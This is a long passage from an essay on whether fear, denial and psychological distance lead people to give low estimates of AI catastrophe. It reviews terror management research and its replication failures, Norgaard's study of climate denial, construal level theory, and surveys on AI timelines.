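Fear can also change what a person wants done without changing her estimate. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people feeling strong emotion neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of measures against the danger. Someone could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% both before and after a frightening news story, but demand a halt to all AI development only after it. An estimate can also stay the same if dread makes a person both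 look harder for reassuring evidence and brace for the worst, since the two effects may cancel out. In a group, the average can stay the same because some members raise their estimates and others lower theirs. An experiment that finds no average effect therefore does not show that fear had no influence.

### Does checking reduce the bias?

Rewards for accuracy made little difference to wishful thinking in the 2007 synthesis, although they might be expected to reduce it if, as the verifiability constraint implies, people are more biased when nobody will check their forecasts. For yes-or-no predictions in games of chance, the odds ratio was 2.09 in the five samples with a reward or an instruction to be accurate, and 2.31 in the seven samples without either. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Krizan and Windschitl warn that there are too few studies to conclude that such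 incentives don't matter.

Bonuses for accuracy might fail in these games because they don't always give people a reason to change an optimistic guess. The bias was largest, though not reliably so, when exactly half the cards were winners, and with such a pack "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right.

Numerical estimates offer slight evidence that paying people for accuracy does reduce wishful thinking. In a 1965 experiment by Pruitt and Hoge, people gave higher probabilities to flashes of light that would earn them money. Among those who would also receive cash for accuracy, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, by Bar-Hillel and Budescu, some participants would get a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by at least 20 points in a week, and others would get one if it didn't. Their estimates showed no bias, but the most accurate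 forecaster was to receive $20, and participants' comments suggested that this prize might have restrained them. Across all the numerical estimates in games of chance, there was practically no bias even without an incentive, so an incentive had almost nothing to reduce.

None of these experiments tests the situation of someone forecasting extinction. Like Engelmann and colleagues, the experimenters varied the reward for accuracy, not whether the forecasts could be checked. To test the verifiability constraint itself, they would have needed forecasts that nobody could ever check.

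Removing the check would free people to err in both directions, but perhaps not equally. It would also remove the prospect of disappointment, which restrains only optimists, so it may favour low estimates of danger.

### When each direction is likelier

Vague evidence makes it easier to play down a danger, as the experiments with hard-to-read patterns showed. Distance in time probably also makes it easier. In a 1998 review that Krizan and Windschitl discuss, Armor and Taylor concluded that unrealistic optimism is most common when an outcome is distant, ambiguous and open to the person's influence. Gilovich and colleagues found that people became less overoptimistic about their performance on a task as it approached. For many people, an AI catastrophe is distant and ambiguous.

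Fear is more likely to raise an estimate when bad news is close and personal, or when underestimating the danger would be a worse mistake than overestimating it. Closeness isn't always enough, since Engelmann and colleagues' participants expected a shock within seconds and still leaned towards safety. Control could lower or raise the estimate. It may encourage a person to believe she can prevent the harm, as Armor and Taylor's conclusion suggests, or give her a reason to add a safety margin, as de Molière's experiments suggest.

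The estimate also depends on which emotion a person feels. Krizan and Windschitl cite work by Lerner and Keltner in which fearful people overestimated their risks and angry people underestimated theirs. Someone mostly angry at AI companies might therefore give a lower probability of catastrophe than someone mostly afraid of what those companies are building, even if the angry person isn't avoiding fear.

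These conditions tend to produce different errors in different people. An engineer waiting for the safety results on a new model expects news soon, may have some say over whether the company releases it, and would face serious consequences for missing a danger. She has good reasons to brace for bad news or to add a safety margin to her estimate. A person who reads that AI might kill everyone by 2040 won't learn anything definite for years and has little to lose by giving a low figure.

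## Terror management theory and the denial of vulnerability

Human extinction would include one's own death, and some psychologists think that people defend themselves against thoughts of death in ways they don't need for thoughts of an electric shock or a lost £5. Their account, terror management theory, grew out of the work of the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), Becker argued that awareness of death, and efforts to deny it, lie behind much of what people do. The book won a Pulitzer Prize, but most academics dismissed his ideas as untestable speculation. Three experimental social psychologists, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, came across Becker's books in 1980 and thought they could test his ideas. They published the first version of their theory in 1986.

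Humans, like other animals, want to stay alive, but they are clever enough to know that they will die, possibly soon and for reasons they can't foresee. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998) argue in *Tales from the Crypt* that this knowledge would leave people too terrified to function if culture did not protect them from it. In their account, a cultural worldview is a set of shared beliefs that makes the world seem stable and meaningful and sets standards for how to live. Self-esteem is a person's sense of meeting those standards. It calms people because, as children, they learned that good behaviour brought their parents' affection and, with it, safety. Those who meet the standards can also hope for immortality, either literal, as in heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic, as when their work or reputation outlasts them.

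If worldviews and self-esteem protect people from the fear of death, reminding people of death should make them cling harder to both. Researchers test this by reminding participants of their own death, a technique called mortality salience. Typically, participants write about the emotions that the thought of their death arouses and what they think will happen to them as they die. A control group answers the same questions about dental pain. After participants spend a few minutes on an unrelated task, the researchers measure worldview defence, for example by asking American participants to judge people who praise or criticize the United States.

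Worldview defence could push a forecast about AI in either direction. After thinking about death, someone with a deep faith in technological progress might dismiss talk of catastrophe more firmly, while someone whose friends and career are tied to preventing a catastrophe might become surer that one is coming. A different part of the theory would have to explain a general tendency towards low probabilities.

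### Immediate and delayed defences

In *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts*, the theory's three founders, Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon (1999), divide people's responses to thoughts of death into two kinds. A person who is consciously thinking about death uses proximal defences. She pushes the thought away, or denies that she is vulnerable and so persuades herself that death is a problem for the distant future. Once the thought has left her attention but can still easily return, she uses distal defences, bolstering her worldview and self-esteem. Proximal defences appear straight after a reminder of death, while distal ones usually appear after a distraction and a delay of five to ten minutes.

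Proximal defences also have to be plausible. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a later article by the theory's founders, says they must "make sense" because they have to imply that death is many years away. Distal defences have no logical connection with death, so a patriotic essay can serve as one.

Immediate and delayed responses to a reminder of death can differ. *Can death be good for your health?* (Goldenberg, 2022) describes a 2004 experiment by Clay Routledge, Jamie Arndt and Jamie Goldenberg with women who took pride in being tanned. Immediately after a reminder of death, the women were more interested in buying strong sunscreen than a control group was. After a delay, they were less interested. They seem to have been thinking about skin cancer at first and about looking good later.

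A question about human extinction is a reminder of death, and people usually answer it within seconds. If the two-stage model is right, they answer when they are most inclined to deny that they are vulnerable, and giving a low probability is an easy way to do that. But denial is not the only proximal defence. Goldenberg points out that people can also feel less vulnerable by taking real precautions, as the women did with the sunscreen. Most people asked about AI have no such precaution to take, which might make denial more tempting for them than for an engineer who can work on safety.

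Goldenberg sees denial in some world leaders' early reactions to COVID-19. Boris Johnson made a point of shaking hands with patients, while Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro compared the virus to seasonal flu. All three were also responsible for economies that a lockdown would damage, so they had reasons to play down the virus even if they did not fear it. It is similarly hard to tell whether an AI executive who calls extinction very unlikely is coping with fear or protecting a business.

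### Denying the trait that shortens life

The closest parallel to understating a risk comes from a 2000 paper by Greenberg and several colleagues. It drew on an earlier method, in which researchers told participants that a certain trait goes with a short life and then asked whether they had it. In *Effects of self-esteem on vulnerability-denying defensive distortions* (Greenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues, 1993), the trait was how emotional a person is. People slanted their descriptions of themselves away from whatever implied an early death. Flattering feedback about their personality removed this bias, except when the researchers had also reminded them of death. In a second study, only people with low self-esteem showed the bias.

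The 2000 experiment also tested timing. Right after a reminder of death, participants denied having the trait linked to a short life. When a distracting task came between the reminder and the question, they no longer denied it and defended their worldview instead. The two-stage model predicts this order of defences.

Nobody in these experiments had to dispute the link between the trait and an early death. They could accept it and change their answer to an earlier question, about themselves. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligent AI will arrive within ten years, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. If extinction can't come about through AI in any other way, she should put its probability at

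0.50 × 0.20 = 10%.

If fear leads her to cut the first figure to 10%, the result is 2%. She can still agree with everything she has read about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and an argument about that danger won't bring her estimate back up.

The comparison has weak points, though. People's ratings of their own emotionality depend heavily on how they choose to describe themselves, and nobody can check the answers, so participants may have changed what they said without changing what they believed. They were also judging their own chances of dying early, whereas the AI question concerns everyone.

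A more recent experiment suggests that this last difference matters. *The proximal and distal effects of mortality salience on COVID‐19‐related health perceptions* (Fairlamb, Cinnirella and Iahr, 2022) reports an online study of 444 people in the spring of 2021. Participants first said how optimistic they were about their health. They then wrote about either death or physical pain, and rated statements about COVID-19 immediately or after a delay. Some statements were about their own vulnerability, such as whether they would become very ill if they caught the virus, and others were about how serious the disease was in general.

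Among people who were very optimistic about their health, an immediate reminder of death lowered perceived vulnerability by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. Among less optimistic people it rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The pattern was absent after a delay, as the two-stage model would predict. The reminder had no reliable effect on how serious anyone thought the disease was, so the very optimistic people seem to have denied only that the virus would harm them. A person can't expect to be spared in the same way if humanity goes extinct. To feel safer, she would have to lower her estimate of the danger itself, and Fairlamb and colleagues found no sign that people did this with the virus.

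Their second study points to another response. The people who reacted to the reminder were those with little optimism about their health. They lost some of their faith in face masks and became less willing to wear one. Someone who responded to AI in this way might keep a high estimate of the risk and conclude that safety research is useless.

*Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* (Maxfield, Solomon and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a reminder of death changes how long people expect to live. The participants were 134 people aged 57 to 87 who were attending a lecture series. They wrote about either death or pain, answered questions about their mood and self-esteem, and then gave the age to which they expected to live. The reminder of death made no difference among those aged 73 or over. Among the younger participants, its effect depended on neuroticism,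 a general proneness to fear and anxiety. It raised expected lifespan by about 8 years in highly neurotic people and lowered it by about 6 years in people low in neuroticism.

The same reminder of death sharply raised some people's estimates of how long they would live and sharply lowered others', and the anxious people were the ones whose estimates rose. Maxfield and colleagues conclude that they were being defensive. But without the reminder, the neurotic people in this age group expected much shorter lives than the others, by almost a year for each point on a 23-point scale, so the reminder may have raised an estimate that was too low to begin with. The timing also fits the theory poorly. Maxfield and colleagues treat a long life expectancy as a proximal defence, which should fade once people stop thinking about death, but the 80 questions about mood and self-esteem gave participants plenty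 of time to do that.

### When nobody is left to remember

Extinction is a special case for terror management theory because it would also end symbolic immortality. A novelist may take comfort in the thought that people will read her books after she dies, but nobody will read them if everyone dies. A person who believes in an immortal soul would lose less, since heaven does not depend on people living on Earth. The theory therefore implies that unbelievers have more reason than believers to resist the idea that humanity will end.

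Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, tested this in five studies by asking people to evaluate a scientific article that predicted the end of humanity. In the first study, firm believers in a soul resisted the article less than other people. In the second, with 81 participants, the researchers checked whether believers simply accept whatever scientists tell them. Believers and unbelievers were about equally willing to accept an unrelated scientific article, but believers were again more accepting of the one predicting humanity's end.

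These two studies compared different kinds of people, who may differ in more than their fear of death. Unbelievers may know more about the evidence on such predictions, for example, and believers may already expect the world to end for religious reasons. In the next three studies, which Levesque (2016) describes for the psychology news site PsyPost, Lifshin and colleagues therefore changed what people were thinking about. In the third study, which had 80 participants, some believers first filled in a questionnaire designed to make them think about living on through their mark on the world. They agreed with the article less than other believers did, presumably because their attention had moved from the soul, which extinction would spare, to a legacy that it would destroy.

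The fourth study, with 144 participants, compared thinking about a legacy with thinking about one's own death and about severe dental pain. Believers agreed with the article least after thinking about a legacy. Thinking about their own death, the standard way to provoke a defence in this field, did not make them resist it in the same way. In the fifth study, with 74 participants, Lifshin and colleagues moved the end of the world to between 50 and 200 years in the future, so that the participants' friends, children and grandchildren would not die in it. Both results held, which suggests that concern for loved ones did not cause them.

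If the same thing happens with AI, people who care most about leaving something behind should be most inclined to reject forecasts of extinction. Many scientists might be among them, and Bengio's recollection that it hurt to think his life's work had done harm fits this prediction. The prediction might not apply to someone who regards intelligent machines as humanity's heirs and expects them to preserve its books and discoveries, because that person's symbolic immortality might survive even the death of every human.

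The studies support this only weakly. Lifshin and colleagues measured agreement with an article, and disagreement could mean anything from thinking its prediction impossible to thinking it a little overconfident. Their samples were also small. In the fourth study, each of the three groups would have had 48 people if they were split evenly, and the main finding concerned only the firm believers among them.

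### The replication record

Small samples are a problem throughout this research, but in 2010 it still looked very solid. A meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues, which Maxfield and colleagues cite, put the average effect of a death reminder at r = 0.35, or d = 0.75. With an effect of that size, the average person reminded of death scores higher than about 77% of the control group.

The best-known attempt to reproduce the effect is Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues that tested whether thinking about death makes Americans more defensive of their country. The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* explains that the project also tested whether the original authors' advice makes a difference, since original researchers often blame a failed replication on the inexperience of the people who ran it. Some laboratories used a procedure developed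 with the original authors, while others designed their own. With 2,220 participants, the average effect was g = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. (For groups of this size, g and d are practically the same.) The effect was slightly larger in the laboratories that the original authors had advised, but neither group of laboratories reproduced the finding.

The theory's supporters disputed which laboratories and participants the team should have excluded. They argued that the analysis risked missing a real effect, a criticism that *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* repeats. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data in many ways, varying which studies they included and what size of effect they expected beforehand. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, most of these analyses gave evidence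 against the effect, so the team's result does not seem to depend on one questionable choice. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad tested 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online, and also failed to find that reminders of death increase patriotism.

In 2025, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues published *Managing the terror of publication bias*, a review of between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They conclude that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most samples were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume an effect of r = 0.18, about half of Burke and colleagues' figure. This corresponds to a d of roughly 0.37, still well above the range Many Labs 4 found plausible.

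The average study had about 28 people in each group. If the true effect is r = 0.18, a study of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Hundreds of published successes therefore suggest that researchers left many failures unpublished, or tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Chen and colleagues recommend 200 people per group, which would raise the chance of detecting the effect to about 95%.

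Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, draws a much harsher conclusion from the same data. It estimates that at most 43% of the significant results are false positives, with an interval from 20% to 100%. The results could therefore all be false, though the data don't show that they are. Chen and colleagues saw signs of better evidence in studies published after psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011, but Replication Index found no improvement beyond what the later studies' larger samples would explain. The dispute is partly about whether an unusually mixed collection of studies contains some good ones. Even on the more generous view, nobody can tell which of the hundreds of findings to trust without repeating the studies.

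### What the failures mean for denial

Many Labs 4 and the two experiments by Sætrevik and Sjåstad tested worldview defence, which is a distal response. They did not measure how vulnerable people felt, so their failures don't directly count against the idea that a frightened person denies being in danger.

Another large replication is more relevant because it concerns the timing on which the two-stage model depends. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected data from 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students wrote about death or dental pain, and some then read an article about a renovated hotel. To see how readily thoughts of death came to mind, the researchers gave many of the students 25 incomplete words, six of which could become words related to death. For example, "COFF _ _" can become "coffee" or "coffin".

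Writing about death brought it to mind only slightly more, adding an average of 0.17 death-related words. Thoughts of death were most accessible immediately, and the students who had first read about the hotel produced about 0.2 fewer such words. Many terror management researchers had expected the opposite. They put a delay into their experiments because they believed that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that the thoughts come back later. Rife and colleagues collected their data during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the control group may also have been thinking about death, so the effect could be larger in ordinary times.

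This result undermines the idea of early suppression but is compatible with early denial. A person can deny that she is vulnerable while thinking about death, which is when she would have most reason to. But the evidence that people do this is limited. It comes mainly from the experiments by Greenberg and colleagues, done when small samples were normal, and the study by Fairlamb and colleagues, which found denial in only some participants. None of these experiments included questions about AI.

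Denial of vulnerability is also the part of terror management theory that depends least on the rest. People who dread an outcome may lean towards believing that it won't happen, as Engelmann and colleagues found with shocks and small losses, and death could be another such outcome. In that case, a low estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe could be defensive even if worldview defence does not exist. The theory's more distinctive prediction for AI, that people resist the idea of extinction because it would destroy their legacy, rests on the five studies by Lifshin and colleagues.

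## Denial and distancing in attitudes to climate change

Most experiments with reminders of death are over within an hour. People have known about climate change for decades, so researchers can study how they live with a large threat year after year, among colleagues and neighbours. AI is a different kind of threat because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and experts disagree about whether to expect one, whereas scientists have measured the warming and broadly agree on its cause. Unlike someone who doubts that the climate is warming, someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone is rejecting a forecast rather than a measurement.

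### Cohen's three kinds of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen, in *States of Denial* (2001), distinguished kinds of denial by what a person denies. He was writing about how people respond to news of atrocities, but many writers on climate change have borrowed his terms.

In literal denial, a person asserts that something did not happen or is not true, as when a government says that there was no massacre. In interpretive denial, she accepts that something happened but gives it another name, as when officials call torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, she accepts the facts of a threat but refuses what they imply for feeling or action. For example, she acknowledges that there was a massacre but isn't disturbed by it and sees no reason to help.

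Each kind of denial would affect a p(doom) differently. In literal denial, a woman whose own evidence supports 10% might insist, against that evidence, that superintelligent AI is impossible, and her figure would fall to nearly zero.

Interpretive denial could lower her figure without changing any of her forecasts. Suppose her 10% consists of a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and an 8% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future to machines. If she starts describing the second outcome as "handing over to our successors", she no longer counts it as a catastrophe and can give her figure as 2%. An interviewer would notice only by asking about each outcome separately. Even then, the new description might reflect her sincere view of what matters.

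A person in implicatory denial still puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, but this doesn't affect how she feels or acts. She isn't minimizing the threat. Because she can say 10% and feel untroubled, she has no need to say 1%, so looking for low estimates would miss this kind of avoidance.

Cohen also points out that denials can be true, or made in good faith. He describes a "denial paradox": to say that someone is denying a fact, one has to assume that in some sense she knows it. Documents may show what someone knew about an atrocity, but to show denial about AI, one would have to show that her own reading of the evidence supports a higher figure than the one she gives. A critic who calls another person's 1% "denial" because he himself believes 20% has not shown this.

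### Someone who says 10% and changes nothing

A man might tell a pollster that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in his lifetime, then go back to work, pay into his pension and never mention the subject again. He would look like a clear case of implicatory denial.

But some of his inaction is sensible. At 10%, he still has a 90% chance of needing the pension. Cohen accepts that a bystander may be right not to intervene in a mugging. He is suspicious of excuses only when a person knows what he can and should do, has the means to do it and runs no risk. If the man is a nurse in a small town, he may know of nothing useful to do about AI. A senator with a vote on an AI bill comes much closer to meeting these conditions. So does an engineer who could move to safety research, although she might have to take a pay cut.

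The man may also say "10%" only to mean that he doesn't know, and people don't rearrange their lives because of a number they use that way. He may believe the figure but never have felt anything about it, which Wiggins thinks is common with AI. Or he may be frightened and keep quiet, since people can care a great deal about something without showing it.

One way to learn more would be to offer him something easy to do that he agrees would help, such as writing to an undecided representative. If he does it, he had probably lacked an opportunity. If he refuses and keeps finding new reasons, implicatory denial becomes a better explanation. His 10% alone can't show which explanation is right, because Hubinger, who spends his working life on the problem, has given a similar figure.

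### How a Norwegian town kept warming out of conversation

The best-known study of implicatory denial is Kari Norgaard's *Living in Denial* (2011), which describes a rural community in western Norway that she calls Bygdaby. Norgaard interviewed residents and observed daily life there during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. The first snow came two months late, ice fishing was impossible, and the ski industry had to spend heavily on artificial snow.

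People in Bygdaby knew about global warming and did not dispute it. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from the book, Norgaard quotes a woman named Vigdis, who often felt afraid when she sat down and thought about melting ice and floods but said the subject didn't enter her everyday life. Kjersti, a teacher at the agricultural school, told Norgaard, "We live in one way, and we think in another," and called this a skill. Norgaard calls it a "double reality", with normal daily life in one and the troubling knowledge in the other.

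In Norgaard's account, norms of emotion and conversation helped keep residents' knowledge of warming apart from their everyday lives. Residents expected one another to control their feelings, and teachers felt they should sound hopeful in front of their pupils. Small talk was supposed to be light, and people kept public discussion to local problems they could manage. Warming was frightening, global and hard to do anything about, so it was rarely a suitable topic.

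This is why Norgaard calls the denial socially organized, where a psychologist might look for a barrier inside each resident's mind. She follows another sociologist, Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that people learn from their community what to notice and what to ignore, just as they learn to look away tactfully when a neighbour is embarrassed. Someone who brought up the melting ice over coffee would have made the others uncomfortable, and they could discourage her from doing it again by changing the subject, without anyone deciding to suppress the topic.

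The study is good evidence that people can know about a threat, fear it and rarely talk about it, but weaker evidence that fear caused the silence. Ingrid, a high-school student, thought that many people tell themselves they can't do anything about warming, which is close to true for one small community in Norway. Fear may also have mattered less than guilt, since Norway owes much of its wealth to oil. Bengio's pain at the thought of having contributed to something destructive was also partly guilt. Norgaard had no second town for comparison, so she couldn't measure how much fear, guilt and a sense of powerlessness each contributed to the silence.

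She also didn't report that residents gave serious warming a low probability. They seem to have managed their discomfort without doing so. If people treat AI the same way, a typical avoider would accept that the danger is real and say so if a researcher asked, but otherwise talk about something else.

### What a shared low figure would look like

People could still adopt a particular number as a social norm. In one office, the usual answer to questions about AI catastrophe might be "one per cent, maybe", where 20% would sound hysterical and zero would sound ignorant. A new employee would learn this answer the way she learns the office jargon. If she has never felt afraid, her 1% isn't defensive minimization. But the custom might have begun with people who were afraid and wanted to end the conversation.

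If this were happening, colleagues would agree more closely on the probability of catastrophe than on the reasons for it. A person might change her estimate after moving to another employer, even though she had learned nothing new about AI, and people might give higher estimates anonymously than in meetings. None of this would be conclusive, because colleagues also read the same papers and may agree for good reasons.

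Cohen describes small cultures of denial inside families, armies and government departments, whose members learn to keep silent about anything that threatens the group's self-image. An AI company whose staff see it as benefiting humanity could be one. Coxon's claim that senior people express fear in private and try to sound sensible in public would fit this description. But group pressure can also favour high estimates, since members of a group formed to prevent an AI catastrophe may think it odd if someone puts the probability at 1%.

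Opinions on AI risk differ between professional groups. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked in AI or had published on it, and 111 took part. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose that career.

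Field also found that 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew less about it were somewhat more likely to think the risks overstated (r = −0.23). He takes this as a sign that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The same correlation could appear if people in the profession had learned to avoid the subject, or if they had been busy with other things.

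### Distance in time, space, society and likelihood

Psychological distance is how far away a threat seems. Psychologists usually divide it into four dimensions: when the harm will come, where, to whom, and how likely it is. A flood that might strike strangers on another continent in 2090 is distant in all four.

The idea of psychological distance comes from Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope's construal level theory, according to which people think about distant things abstractly and close things in concrete detail. The kinds of distance also affect one another, so something far off in time may seem less likely as well. If that is right, a person who believes that superintelligent AI is 50 years away might underestimate the chance of catastrophe without being frightened or having any argument for the lower figure.

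Extinction doesn't fit the scheme neatly. It would affect everyone everywhere, so it could seem distant only in time or likelihood. But a p(doom) is itself an estimate of likelihood, so saying that someone gives a low one because extinction seems unlikely is circular. Of the scheme's distances, only distance in time could help explain a low p(doom).

Attempts to replicate the main experiments behind construal level theory have mostly failed. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested all four dimensions of distance with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They found an effect of d = 0.08 for time, compared with 0.92 in an original experiment, and 0.04 for space, compared with 0.55. The effect of likelihood was 0.03. The effect of social distance was opposite to the predicted direction, and it disappeared when the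 researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. A separate team repeated 20 randomly chosen studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate, according to the conference abstract *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025).

Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the multi-country project had many inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. They reanalysed some of its data, ran a new study and found an effect of time in both. The dispute is about whether distance makes people think abstractly. Whichever side is right, the four dimensions can still be a useful way to describe how people see a threat, and researchers can ask about them directly in surveys.

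### Do people see climate change as far away?

In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) report a survey of 1,822 people chosen to represent the population of Great Britain, who were interviewed in person in early 2010. 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects of climate change, and very few thought the effects were more than 50 years away. About 53% expected their local area to be affected, while 30% did not. Many also thought developing countries would suffer most, which is compatible with expecting harm at home.

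Spence and colleagues found that people who saw climate change as closer and more certain were more concerned about it. These perceptions together accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern. People who saw climate change as distant were also less prepared to cut their energy use, but this link shrank by about three-quarters once the researchers controlled for concern. However, people who saw it as distant in the sense that poor countries would bear the worst of it were more prepared to act.

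These are correlations from a single survey, and part of the link comes from how the survey measured uncertainty. The measure included whether respondents thought people exaggerate the seriousness of climate change, and anyone who thinks so will naturally report less concern. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Seeing a threat as distant may keep people calm, worried people may come to see it as close, or those who don't want to use less energy may prefer to think there is plenty of time.

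*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that seeing climate change as distant is a major obstacle to action. The psychologist Ben Newell explains the findings in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people saw climate change as happening now and nearby. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had begun. People who saw it as more distant did not consistently do less about it. Campaigners had tried for years to make climate change feel closer, for example by showing its effects on people's own region, but 30 studies offered very little evidence that reducing the distance leads to more action.

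Bygdaby fits this account better than the older one. Its residents could see that the snow was missing, but this didn't lead them to talk about warming. People can apparently live with a threat without seeing it as distant. But most of the studies in the review were about action, so they can't show whether some people see a threat as further off to feel better. They do show that if people do this, it isn't the main reason they don't act.

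Distance may instead change what people base their judgments on. In two experiments reported in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, people who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk, and those who focused on near effects relied more on their fear. If the same is true of AI, someone with a long timeline would base a low estimate mostly on her doubts. Fear would have little direct influence on the estimate, although an earlier fright might have led her to favour the long timeline.

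### Bringing risks closer with AI

Research on distance and AI has mostly concerned jobs. In a March 2024 study of 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the earlier dates generally made people no more concerned about losing jobs and no more supportive of policies such as retraining. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suspect that people found that date more believable.

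The dates participants read had little effect on when they themselves expected job losses, so this result doesn't show that distance is irrelevant. A participant who read "2026" and disbelieved it would not have seen the threat as any closer.

A newer method does make risks feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants write a story about their own lives after some event, with an AI system supplying details that fitted their circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Writing a story increased the sense of closeness more than reading a ready-made one on the same topic, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

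Opinions about policy moved less predictably. The effect was 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, and writing about science funding made no significant difference compared with writing about something unrelated. So making a risk feel closer may change what people want done, depending on the risk. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not study AI catastrophe or ask for probabilities. If someone used their method to do both, a rise in p(doom) would suggest that distance had been keeping it low, though the rise might also come from the attention that writing a vivid story draws to the outcome.

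Many people do seem unmoved by the prospect of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The paper lists avoidance of thoughts about death among the possible reasons. A study from the University of Zurich likewise found that most people worry more about AI's immediate harms than about a future threat to humanity. Both results can be explained without a psychological defence, since people may think extinction less likely than losing a job, or see less that they could do about it. Experiments on climate campaigns have examined other reasons that alarming messages can fail.

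### Long AI timelines

Some people put the chance of an AI catastrophe low because they think very capable AI is a long way off. They might be distancing themselves from a frightening thought, as people do when they tell themselves they won't die for a long time, or they might simply believe that AI will take that long.

The link between expecting superintelligent AI to arrive late and giving a low probability of catastrophe is partly arithmetic. Suppose a woman thinks that it will arrive in 60 years and would then have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Her probability of catastrophe in the next ten years should be close to zero, and no motive is needed to explain that. But her probability that it ever happens should still be about 20%. If she says 1% for that too, she is treating a delayed catastrophe as an unlikely one, unless she has a further reason, such as a belief that researchers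 will use the extra decades to make AI safe. That belief is reasonable, but others can ask her to defend it.

In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about." This statement combines a claim about timing with one about concern, so someone could agree with it while thinking that catastrophe is quite likely in 2150. Yet 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42 and 77 add up to 119, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. These experts may be showing something like implicatory denial, or they may have had nearer dangers in mind that don't require AGI.

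If people defend themselves by pushing bad outcomes into the future, they should expect bad outcomes later than good ones. A 2024 Swedish survey of 1,026 people, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), allows a rough check. It asked whether AI would bring about six developments and, if so, when. The last column below is calculated from the survey's results by dividing the share who expected each development within ten years by the share who expected it at all.

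| Development | Expected it at some point | Of those, expected it within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 69% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 41% | 68% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40% | 50% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 39% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 28% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 28% | 46% |

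People expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy about as soon as medical breakthroughs, and sooner than better living standards, so they did not generally place bad outcomes further in the future. Uncontrollable superintelligence was the exception, and nearly a third of those who expected it put it more than 20 years away. It is the most frightening item on the list, but it is also the most technically demanding, which may explain the late dates. People also gave a fairly late date for AI that could do every job, an outcome Fors Connolly and colleagues regard as neither good nor bad in itself. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job, which is hard to reconcile with a strong urge to deny the threat.

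The results by age are also slight evidence against distancing. For a person of 80, "more than 20 years" probably means "after my death", so older people could most easily have used that answer to distance themselves from the threat. Yet among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to give earlier dates (r = −0.19). The survey can't rule out distancing in some individuals. It also had a response rate of only 25%, and different people answered the question about timing for each development.

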